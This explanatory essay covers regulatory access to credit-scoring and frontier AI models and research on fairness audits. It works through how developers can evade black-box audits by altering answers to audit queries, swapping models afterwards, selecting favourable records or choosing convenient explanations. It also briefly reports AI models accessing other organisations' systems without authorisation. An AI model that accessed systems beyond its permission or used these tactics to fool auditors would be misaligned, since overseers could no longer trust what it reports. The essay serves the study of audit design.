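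Even if a financial supervisor obtains the source code for a credit-scoring model, the program that trains or runs the model reveals little about what it learned, which is in the weights. Article 74 of the EU's 2024 AI Act mentions neither the weights nor the trained model. An annex to the Act does give access to trained models and their parameters, as a last resort, to the outside bodies that certify certain high-risk systems, but those bodies don't certify credit-scoring systems. A financial supervisor could argue that its other powers extend to the weights, though a vendor would probably contest this.

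Those other powers come from the EU's general law on product safety checks, Regulation 2019/1020, which Article 74 leaves intact. It lets authorities make unannounced inspections, and it lets them obtain product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 allows them to use both powers remotely. For a hosted scoring model, taking a sample would presumably mean submitting loan applications through the lender's website without revealing who sent them, so the vendor could not give the supervisor's test cases special treatment. No court seems to have decided how the sampling power applies to a model on somebody else's server, but it may be more useful than the right to documents because it does not depend on the vendor's honesty.

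In the 2024 text, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also see the documentation. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether the system has broken equality law, they can ask the supervisor to organise technical tests. The Act's confidentiality rules cover anything the supervisor obtains under Article 74, so the lender might never learn what its supervisor found in the vendor's files.

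A provider that breaches its duties, including the duty to cooperate with authorities, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for incorrect or misleading answers is €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower figure in each case.

The vendor may also be unable to answer a supervisor's questions because it built its product on another company's general-purpose model. The supervisor can then ask for help from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, according to the 2024 recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces. *Article 75, EU AI Act*, which also predates the Omnibus, gives the Office 30 days to pass on any information it considers relevant.

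### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Suppose the vendor uses a language model to write the reasons in refusal letters. Under Article 53, the model's developer must give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits, including its architecture and the type and origin of its training data. The vendor would receive this documentation, but the lender would not, since it doesn't build anything on the model.

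The AI Office has more power than the vendor. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a "systemic risk" (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. In December 2026, European officials can demand to test the language model that writes the refusal letter, but the Act's rules for the model that rejected the application have not yet taken effect. The Office's tests would not help the applicant much, because they cover the general-purpose rules and large-scale dangers,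 not whether the letter gives the true reason for the refusal.

The Omnibus added Articles 75a to 75d, which let the AI Office request information, run evaluations and impose fines on certain operators, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The 2024 Act already put the Office in charge of systems whose maker had also built the underlying general-purpose model. A scoring vendor that rents its language model from another company would not fall into that group.

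Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that summer. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. They also promise to give some outside researchers free access after release and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish what they find.

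The Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it never specifies what this means in practice. "Appropriate" can refer to best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they propose a level of access for each:

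- **Best practice:** black-box access and minimal information, perhaps for a minor update.
- **State of the art:** some view of the model's internal values and substantial information, perhaps for a large jump in capability.
- **More innovative:** white-box access and comprehensive information, perhaps when the decision to release depends on the result.

This is their unofficial reading. If it is right, a signatory can keep its promise by letting an evaluator only send queries. Evaluators may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations they describe take more than 20 business days. They argue that evaluators with more access would miss fewer dangerous capabilities, and that other industries have already learned to manage the security risks.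 Whether those risks can be managed is less certain for model weights, because a thief who copies them has the whole product.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including their approach to using third parties to assess it. When they release a model, they must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer that involved none could comply by saying so. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

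Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this kind of disclosure, which New York's law also requires, with the independent verification that Illinois has added. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring software, but its law covers particular tools, not the companies that develop frontier models.

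According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses largely the same definitions as California's law. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, but defines an incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Deceptive behaviour by a model counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations'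 systems without authorisation. Cases like these would probably fall outside the definition unless they caused such harm or involved that kind of deception. The definition would certainly exclude a case in which a scoring model wrongly refused 10,000 borrowers.

From 1 January 2028, developers above the $500 million threshold must hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the act does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same one. The act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether also earning consulting fees from the developer would disqualify an auditor.

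The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, but has no express right to query the model or inspect its weights. Since the audit covers compliance, and one rule forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, an auditor could argue that it must test the model to know whether the developer's statements about that risk are true. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on site and restricting note-taking. These measures would make a detailed report hard to write and even harder to defend later.

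The report must explain the auditor's methods, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe and justify what it removes. The state also receives the redacted copy, and officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a version with the permitted redactions. However, another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, though the act doesn't specify how.

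Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer that just passes the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest companies it is a far smaller share. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit duty. The Illinois act would accept compliance with a federal regime instead only if that regime required audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

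### What the White House accord fixes about its auditors

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. (Later government statements list SpaceX in place of xAI.) Mascellino describes four layers of oversight that each company should have: internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also summarizes the terms as self-policing.

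The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committee is less firm, as the companies "will aim" for it to meet by the same date, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

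The accord commits the companies to having an auditor, which should be external and independent and should report to the board committee. The published terms leave nearly everything else to the companies. They do not define independence or rule out an auditor that owns shares in the company or sells it other services. They give the auditor no right of access to documents, staff or model weights, or even to query the model. Nobody outside the company is entitled to the report, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Under these terms, the company controls the auditor's pay, scope and report, although it could give up some of that control in the contract.

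The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. A good auditor could use that month to criticise drafts of the standards, but if it helped write them, it would later be assessing its own work. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, and the accord states that legislators might eventually write its measures into law.

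The federal government also tests some models through a centre called CAISI, which has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. That commentary argues that CAISI is not independent of the industry and concentrates on national security. After an executive order in June, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access before a release.

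### How the regimes apply to the lender and its vendor

| Regime | Who may ask | Whom | For what | At which stage | Maximum penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | Provider of a high-risk system | Its suppliers | Information and technical access, by written agreement | When the provider builds and maintains the system, from 2 December 2027 | No EU-wide maximum in the 2024 text |
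| AI Act, instructions for use | Operator | Provider | Accuracy, risks and limits | On supply of the system, from 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 74 | National supervisor | Provider | Documents and data sets; source code as a last resort | Once the system is on the market; in practice from 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Its developer | Documentation of capabilities and limits | Before and after they build it in; already applies to newer models | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
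| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Developer of a general-purpose model | Documents, information and access to the model | Any time since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators | Signatories | "Appropriate" access, information and time | Before release; some access afterwards | None in the Code |
| California SB 53 | Nobody; the state receives reports | Frontier developers | Incident reports; risk frameworks from large developers | Within 15 days of discovering an incident; on release | $1 million per violation |
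| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | Six signatories | Not specified | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for a report | None |

None of the American rows covers the lender's scoring model, a specialised model that predicts repayment and takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to train. If the vendor rents a language model from OpenAI to write its refusal letters, OpenAI's auditor will examine OpenAI's safety controls, and the lender may eventually read a redacted summary. That summary won't show whether "credit history too short" was the reason the applicant was refused.

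From December 2027, the lender in Dublin could expect instructions for use that include accuracy figures, and its supervisor could ask for the training data or apply for a loan under a false name. The Act would still give the lender itself no right to see the training data or have someone it trusts test the model. It could get these only by contract, as in the United States.

An American lender might benefit indirectly. A vendor that sells the same model in Europe will have to write the full technical documentation for European supervisors, so it could no longer cite the cost of preparing it as a reason to refuse an American customer a copy. It could still refuse on grounds of confidentiality, and the lender would then have to decide whether to buy the model without the documentation.

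## What can be proved from a model's answers alone

An auditor with only black-box access can measure the gap between two groups' approval rates if the vendor answers as it would for any applicant. But auditors usually announce official audits, and a burst of test queries is easy to spot, so the vendor can change some of its answers. It could also answer honestly and replace the model afterwards. If the auditor works from past decisions, the vendor could choose which ones to hand over. Mathematicians have studied all of these tactics, and most of their results are discouraging for the auditor.

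### How few answers a developer must change

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a developer that changes its answers during the audit, much as Meta deleted scam adverts that matched Japanese regulators' own searches. The auditor passes the model if the demographic parity gap in the audit set is no larger than a fixed tolerance. The developer knows which queries belong to the audit and which group each applicant is in, and it can reverse any approval or refusal without changing the model.

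Each altered answer changes the approval rate of one group. In a group of 200, one answer is worth 1/200, or half a percentage point. An answer counts for more in a smaller group, so the cheapest plan is to alter answers there. To pass, the developer must therefore change at least

(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

answers, rounded up. With 400 queries split evenly and a gap one percentage point above the tolerance, that is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The developer approves two people it would have refused and passes. If only 40 of the 400 applicants came from the smaller group, one altered answer would be enough.

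The lender in the running example has a gap of 9 points, with 1,000 applicants in each group. To bring the gap down to a 5-point tolerance, its vendor would have to alter 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 of the 2,000 answers. The vendor could do so with a short list of exceptions on its server.

### Catching altered answers with canaries

An auditor can include *canaries*, which are queries whose true answers it already knows. If the developer alters the answer to one, the auditor will detect the change.

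A canary works only if the developer doesn't recognise it. Call the probability of this q. If the developer alters m of the n answers, an unrecognised canary is among them with probability m/n, so each canary exposes the developer with probability qm/n. The chance that all k canaries fail is (1 − qm/n)^k, if they succeed or fail independently, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

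If two of 400 answers are altered and q = 0.8, each canary has a 0.4 per cent chance of success, and five canaries together have about a 2 per cent chance. For a 50 per cent chance of catching the developer, the auditor would need about 170 canaries, so it would have to know the true answers to over 40 per cent of its audit set.

Canaries are also hard to obtain for a credit model. Godinot and colleagues suggest paying people to label examples or querying the developer's public interface beforehand. But people who can recognize a hateful post have no way to know what score a private model gives a borrower. The lender has old scores on file, but the vendor has them too and could keep its answers to those applications unchanged, which would push q towards zero. A changed answer might also be the result of a legitimate update to the model since then. A supervisor that can apply for loans under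 a false name could collect new answers just before the audit, though it would still have to disguise the repeated applications.

### Hiding the sample from the developer

The remedy that Godinot and colleagues propose is to make the developer answer many more queries than the auditor will look at, without telling it which ones matter. It works as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
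2. The developer runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table.
3. The developer sends the auditor a digest, a code computed from the table. The digest reveals none of the answers, but it commits the developer to them, because a changed table would no longer match.
4. The auditor secretly draws 400 candidates at random and adds its canaries, which are also in the candidate set.
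5. The auditor fetches these answers by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in a database without revealing which entry. It encrypts a list that has a 1 at the wanted position and 0 everywhere else. The developer multiplies its table by the encrypted list, which it cannot read, and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can open.
6. The auditor checks that the results came from the committed table, compares the canaries with their known answers and calculates the gap.

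In the paper's timings, after some preparation, the online cryptographic steps took only about 28 milliseconds for a 128-mebibyte table and 3.6 seconds for an 8-gibibyte one. The developer doesn't have to change its model, and the auditor doesn't need to see more answers than in an ordinary audit, which should matter to a vendor worried about copying.

The developer now has to alter answers without knowing the sample. If it reduces the gap among all 2,000 candidates to exactly the tolerance, a random sample of 400 will show a larger gap about half the time, and the developer will fail. To pass reliably, it must reduce the gap below the tolerance by a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues prove that a margin of √(2 ln(4/δ)/s) is large enough, where δ is the risk of failure the developer accepts and s is the size of the smaller group in the sample. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, δ is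 0.05, and with s = 200 the margin is about 0.209.

The candidate set has 1,000 applicants in each group, so the developer can pass with (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220, altered answers. Each canary now has a 0.8 × 220/2,000 = 8.8 per cent chance of exposing the developer, and five canaries together have a chance of about 37 per cent, up from 2 per cent.

It is probably too optimistic, though. The theorem shows that 220 alterations are enough for a 95 per cent chance of passing, not that they are necessary, although the paper sometimes describes the result as a lower bound on the developer's effort. A tighter version in the paper's appendix lowers the number to 198 and the detection rate to 34 per cent. The true requirement is lower still. If the model approves about half of all applicants, a standard normal approximation suggests that about 84 alterations would be enough, and five canaries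 would detect these only about 16 per cent of the time.

A developer who accepts a 50 per cent chance of passing needs only ten alterations. Ten out of 2,000 is the same share as two out of 400, so the canaries again catch the developer 2 per cent of the time. Hiding the sample therefore helps only because the developer wants a safety margin. Enlarging the candidate set raises the number of alterations but not their share, and the chance of detection depends on the share. A larger audit set measures the gap more precisely, but it also shrinks the margin a cheating developer needs, so each canary is less likely to catch the cheating.

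The figure of 220 also applies only when the tolerance is at least 21 percentage points, because the developer can't reduce a gap below zero. With a more realistic tolerance of 5 points and a true gap of 6, the most the developer can do is remove the whole gap, which takes 60 alterations and is detected about 11 per cent of the time. By the same approximation, the developer would then pass about 74 per cent of the time. An honest developer whose model had no gap would pass equally often, so an audit of this size would fail such a model about one time in four.

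### Results on credit, court and hate-speech data

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models they trained on three datasets: credit-card defaults, the COMPAS records of American defendants (used to predict reoffending) and HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts. They measured each model's gap, set the tolerance at half of it, and calculated how many answers a developer would alter to have an 80 per cent chance of passing, without staging any cheating. The last two columns show the chance of catching the developer with 50 canaries and q = 0.8.

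| Data and groups compared | Gap (points) | Smaller group's share | Developer knows the sample | Sample hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 2.8 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, education | 4.4 | 18% | 15% | 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 | 46% | 8% | 15% |
| Credit, age | 2.7 | 37% | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

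Hiding the sample roughly doubles the detection rate where that rate is low, but the size of that improvement depends on the tolerance chosen. In all seven cases the safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so the developer can't reach its target under the theorem. The paper instead counts the alterations needed to remove the whole gap. A developer that knows the sample removes only half the gap, so hiding the sample doubles the share of altered answers by construction.

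The results for HateDay are poor because the gap is under one point and the smaller group makes up only 8 per cent of the candidates, so the developer needs to alter just 26 of 36,450 answers. This is troubling for fairness audits, which often exist to protect small groups. The paper recommends balanced samples, but the auditor could also put all 50 canaries in the smaller group, where the fewest alterations are needed. The same formula then gives a detection rate of about 29 per cent instead of 2.8. A developer that guessed this could alter answers in the larger group instead, but it would need to alter well over 250.

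The developer still knows all the candidates, so it could treat only those 2,000 people equally. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger design in which the model computes directly on encrypted queries and the developer never sees any candidates, but they consider it too slow and restrictive for now.

### When the auditor has its own outcome data

An auditor may know the right answer for a loan applicant, for example because the borrower later repaid, without knowing what the model would predict. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies whether such data can expose a developer that gives the auditor fairer answers than it gives its users. The auditor tests the answers for equality between groups and for accuracy. If they contain more errors than a competent model should make, the auditor concludes that the developer altered them.

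The auditor must keep its data secret, so it cannot rely on a public benchmark. A short proof shows that a developer that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can choose a set that is both plausible and equal, if one exists.

Even secret data help the auditor only when the true outcomes differ between groups. Suppose 60 per cent of group A and 51 per cent of group B repaid their loans. A developer that falsely reports equal approval rates has to approve more defaulters or refuse more people who repaid, so its answers fit the records less well. If both groups repaid equally often, answers with equal approval rates fit the records well, and under the paper's assumptions the auditor cannot detect the lie.

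Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that an honest model is always accurate enough to look plausible. But an honest developer that had given up some accuracy to treat groups more equally, as Upstart's monitor proposed, might fail this accuracy test and appear dishonest. The auditor could avoid this by tolerating more errors from the model, but it would then also accept more altered answers.

In experiments with census data on employment in Minnesota and with photographs of celebrities, developers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points by applying standard methods for repairing unfair models only to the answers in the audit. As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 queries, the gap that a developer could hide fell towards zero in one of the four settings, recognising smiles. In the other three, some of it remained at every audit size. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few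 errors and altered answers stand out. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so the lender could probably still hide some of a gap from a large audit. The auditor also can't check the refusals, because refused applicants have no repayment records.

### When the developer changes the model after the audit

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a developer that answers every query honestly and then replaces its model. They assume the new model can't contradict the earlier answers, because the auditor could repeat a query and notice. An audit is *manipulation-proof* if every model the developer could still switch to has nearly the same gap as the auditor measured.

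Whether this is possible depends on what the auditor knows about the kind of model. Suppose the vendor has committed to approving everyone whose income is above some cut-off, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. The auditor can find the right one in ten queries by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. Any later model of this kind that agrees with those answers has the same cut-off, so the gap cannot change. Ten random queries would usually leave many cut-offs possible.

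Random sampling can accurately measure the current gap between groups and still offer little protection against later changes to the model. Yan and Zhang describe a model that can give any combination of answers for the people in one group. The auditor queries a random half of them and gets an accurate estimate of the gap. The developer then changes the model's answers for the other half, which can move the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

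Yan and Zhang also describe the best possible fixed strategy. At each step, the auditor chooses the query that leaves the fewest further queries to make if the answer is the less helpful one. The auditor stops when all the models that fit the answers have nearly the same gap. Even estimating how many queries this takes is computationally intractable in general, so they offer a practical alternative in which the auditor guesses a model and picks queries that either settle the gap or prove the guess wrong. This needs somewhat more queries, and their experiments covered only linear models on small datasets.

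More flexible models remove most of this advantage. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling. The auditor of such a model can't infer anything about one applicant's score from another's. Before any queries, the gap between the two groups could be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. Each query narrows that range only by the applicant's share of their group, so the remaining width is 2 minus the sum of the fractions checked in the two groups. Checking 10 per cent of both groups leaves a width of 1.8, and reducing it to 0.1 would require checking 95 per cent of both.

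Real models are less flexible than this, so the 2024 paper also reports tests of about 500 configurations of four common model types on three datasets. Configurations that could fit random labels better left more room for later changes. The configurations that predicted best on new data were often easy to audit, especially on the two larger datasets, so an honest developer may well produce an auditable model without trying. But a dishonest one could usually choose the configuration that was hardest to audit and lose less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or should require developers to supply certificates of fairness that are easy to verify.

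*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness such a developer could add. In the running example, the vendor could widen the gap by approving the 400 people it refused in group A and refusing the 510 it approved in group B, a total of 910 changes. If the auditor has checked 400 of these 910 people, 510 changes remain, and the gap can grow by 510/1,000, or 51 points, from 9 to 60. The auditor would have to check all 910 to rule out any increase.

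Auditors normally want a balanced sample that gives a roughly correct estimate of the gap. These requirements make the problem worse, because auditors must use queries on people whose answers the developer has no reason to change. With 400 queries, equal numbers from each group and an estimate within one point of the truth, the gap can grow by at least 69 points according to the formula.

These are worst cases, since no lender profits from making its gap as large as possible, and real models can't change every answer independently. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, the increases were well below the theoretical figures. On the COMPAS data, developers using logistic regression, a simple type of model, had very little room left to increase the gap once the auditor had checked about 50 records. Choosing the queries carefully helped more with neural networks, which are more flexible.

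Another approach is for the auditor to learn only how the model's answers compare between groups, without reconstructing the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) takes this approach and answers a question that Yan and Zhang left open about how many queries such an audit needs. The approach also makes the vendor's model harder to copy. One version tolerates a developer that corrupts some of its answers, as long as the probability of corruption stays below one half. That may not cover a developer that always lies about the same few applicants, which is the easiest way to cheat in an ordinary audit.

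### When the developer chooses the records

A firm that selects the past decisions for the auditor can mislead the auditor without altering any answers, by picking favourable records. The stricter lender described earlier has a disparate impact ratio of 0.40, and an honest sample of 100 people from each group would contain about 15 approvals from A and 6 from B. If the firm instead submits a sample with 12 and 10, the ratio is 0.83, above the usual minimum of 0.8. A supervisor with the full data would find it hard to object, because a random sample would include ten or more approvals from B about 8 per cent of the time. With 1,000 people from each group, the firm would have to submit 100 approvals from B where the supervisor expects about 60, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain.

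Lafargue and colleagues tested more sophisticated versions on seven datasets. Some methods drew favourable records more often while changing the overall statistics as little as possible. Others edited records or replaced them with similar real ones. The simulated supervisor compared each sample with the full data using several statistical tests at the 95 per cent level. The firm knew the tests, so it could keep drawing samples and submit the fairest one that passed all of them.

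When the sample contained 10 per cent of the records, the firm could reach a ratio of 0.8 undetected on three of the seven datasets. On census data about income, the ratio rose from 0.67 to 0.95. On bank-fraud data, it rose from 0.35 to a perfect 1.0, because only about 1 per cent of the cases were positive, so a few changes were enough. On the other four datasets, the best undetected ratios ranged from 0.35 to 0.54. Doubling the sample limited the firm to 0.84 on the income data and 0.80 on the bank-fraud data, and on one dataset the firm could not improve its ratio at all without being caught. Methods that edited applicants' details were generally easier to detect than those that selected or swapped real records.

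Lafargue and colleagues recommend larger samples and a combination of tests, but their first advice is not to let the audited firm choose the sample. This advice also applies to the hidden-sample protocol, since a developer that proposes the candidate set could fill it with cases that make its model look good before the auditor draws from it. The lender's auditor can easily avoid this problem by drawing candidates from the lender's own record of applicants and asking the vendor only for the scores.

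## Whether explanations supplied by the developer can be trusted

A letter refusing credit gives a reason as well as a decision. An auditor who could rely on a reason such as "credit history too short" would learn what drove the decision, which the scores alone don't show. But the vendor's software picks the reason, and the vendor may prefer one that nobody will dispute. Outsiders who have only the decisions and the reasons usually can't tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

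### How a refusal letter gets its reason

The vendor can give the reason as a *local post-hoc explanation*. It is local because it covers a single decision, and post-hoc because a separate method produces it after the model's decision. Such methods work on almost any model, and the vendor can use them without disclosing the model.

Suppose the vendor's model is a short formula. Every applicant starts with a score of 0.35. The model adds 0.02 for each year of credit history and 0.004 for each $1,000 of income, and it subtracts 0.05 if the applicant lives in a listed postcode. An applicant with three years of history, an income of $30,000 and a listed postcode scores 0.35 + 0.06 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.48, just below the cut-off of 0.5.

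A popular method called LIME generates many artificial applications similar to the real one and collects the model's answers. It fits a simple formula to those answers, usually giving more weight to the closest applications, and reports the inputs with the largest effects. Here it would roughly recover the vendor's own formula. One more year of history adds 0.02 to the score and $10,000 more income adds 0.04, so the main reason still depends on how much income somebody decides to treat as equivalent to a year of history.

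SHAP, another popular method, compares the applicant with a reference group and divides the difference in score among the inputs. For a formula that only adds and subtracts, each input's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The result depends on the group:

| Reference group | Credit history | Income | Postcode | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
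| All applicants (average 10 years and $50,000; 20% in listed postcodes) | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.04 | Short credit history |
| Recent graduates (average 4 years and $55,000; 20% in listed postcodes) | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.04 | Low income |
| Applicants from listed postcodes (average 8 years and $40,000) | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0 | Short credit history |

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, an applicant who was denied a loan would have got it with one more year of credit history, $5,000 more income, or the same file but an unlisted postcode.

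A vendor could truthfully give any of several reasons for the same decision. Suppose a model marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and this leads it to refuse someone a loan. If the vendor explains the refusal by comparing the applicant only with others from those postcodes, the explanation won't mention the postcode. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank tells a refused applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, but not that they would also have got it if they belonged to the favoured group.

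### The argument that such explanations cannot serve the law

When a developer debugs its own model, everyone involved wants an informative explanation. When a bank refuses a loan and the applicant might sue, the bank would rather give a reason that the applicant can't use. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the bank's situation adversarial and argue that local post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for it. Their argument has five premises:

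1. The law wants explanations so that people can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. Only a true explanation serves these aims.
2. A provider that expects a challenge has no incentive to reveal how its model really works.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each method measures something different about the model.
4. The provider chooses the method, its settings, any reference group and the model itself, so it can usually find a plausible explanation that suits it.
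5. An outsider can rule out unreasonable explanations but cannot show that one plausible explanation is more correct than another.

The provider can therefore choose an explanation for its own benefit, and no one can prove that it did. The law's aims then fail even if the provider never falsifies a calculation. Bordt and colleagues wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and took these aims partly from that draft and partly from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Their argument relies on the aims, so it doesn't depend on the draft's wording.

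They support the fourth premise with experiments. Four methods gave very different explanations of the same decision about the same person in American census data. On German Credit, a public dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactuals. On diabetes records, two types of model agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on the model. A vendor could therefore choose between two equally good models based partly on which one's explanations are more convenient.

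In a test on breast-cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model that was 96 per cent accurate were hard to tell from its explanations of a model trained on random labels, which was 36 per cent accurate. If this holds more widely, a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence even that the model works.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner would gain little from the explanations anyway. The examiner must be able to query the model even to check whether the explanations match it. With that access, the examiner can design their own tests and check the model directly for unequal treatment.

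### Objections to the argument

A decision can have several true explanations. An applicant who learns that $5,000 more income would have been enough can act on that, even if the letter doesn't mention that their postcode also mattered. The argument is therefore stronger for applicants who want to contest a decision than for those who want to do better next time. But a true counterfactual can go out of date. When Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one model of the German Credit data, fewer than half also worked for another type of model trained on the same data. An applicant who earns the extra $5,000 and returns after the vendor has replaced its model may well be refused again.

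A regulator could also prescribe the explanation method, its settings and the reference group. Bordt and colleagues accept that researchers have found sensible defaults for some settings, but they see no principled reason to prefer one method overall. A regulator may not need such a reason, since accounting standards often pick one of several defensible conventions so that companies can't each pick the most flattering. A prescribed method would stop the vendor from switching reference groups between letters, but the vendor would still design the model being explained.

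The two sides' interests partly overlap. A lender loses money by refusing people who would repay, so it has some reason to tell them how to qualify. It has much less reason to tell them about a postcode rule that might be unlawful. Bordt and colleagues treat the developer and the user of a model as one party because their interests typically align, but in the running example those interests may differ. The lender is responsible for a reason that it got from the vendor and cannot check, so even an honest lender can unknowingly send a misleading letter.

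Direct testing makes explanations redundant only if the vendor answers test queries honestly and the tester can send enough of them, and an applicant can't send thousands. If the vendor alters its answers, explanations might help a little, because the vendor must also keep those answers consistent with the reasons it has already given. Bordt and colleagues themselves say that researchers still need to work out what an examiner can establish through queries.

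For cases where society won't allow the developer any discretion, they instead propose a model simple enough to read. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this against a dishonest developer. They may be right, because although one-line summaries of the invented formula are as ambiguous as any others, anyone who saw the formula itself would notice the postcode deduction.

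### Checking explanations against decisions

A consumer group could help refused applicants pool the letters explaining their refusals and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many letters this would take. Their auditor receives a random sample of people, with the model's decision about each person and an explanation of each decision, but can't query the model.

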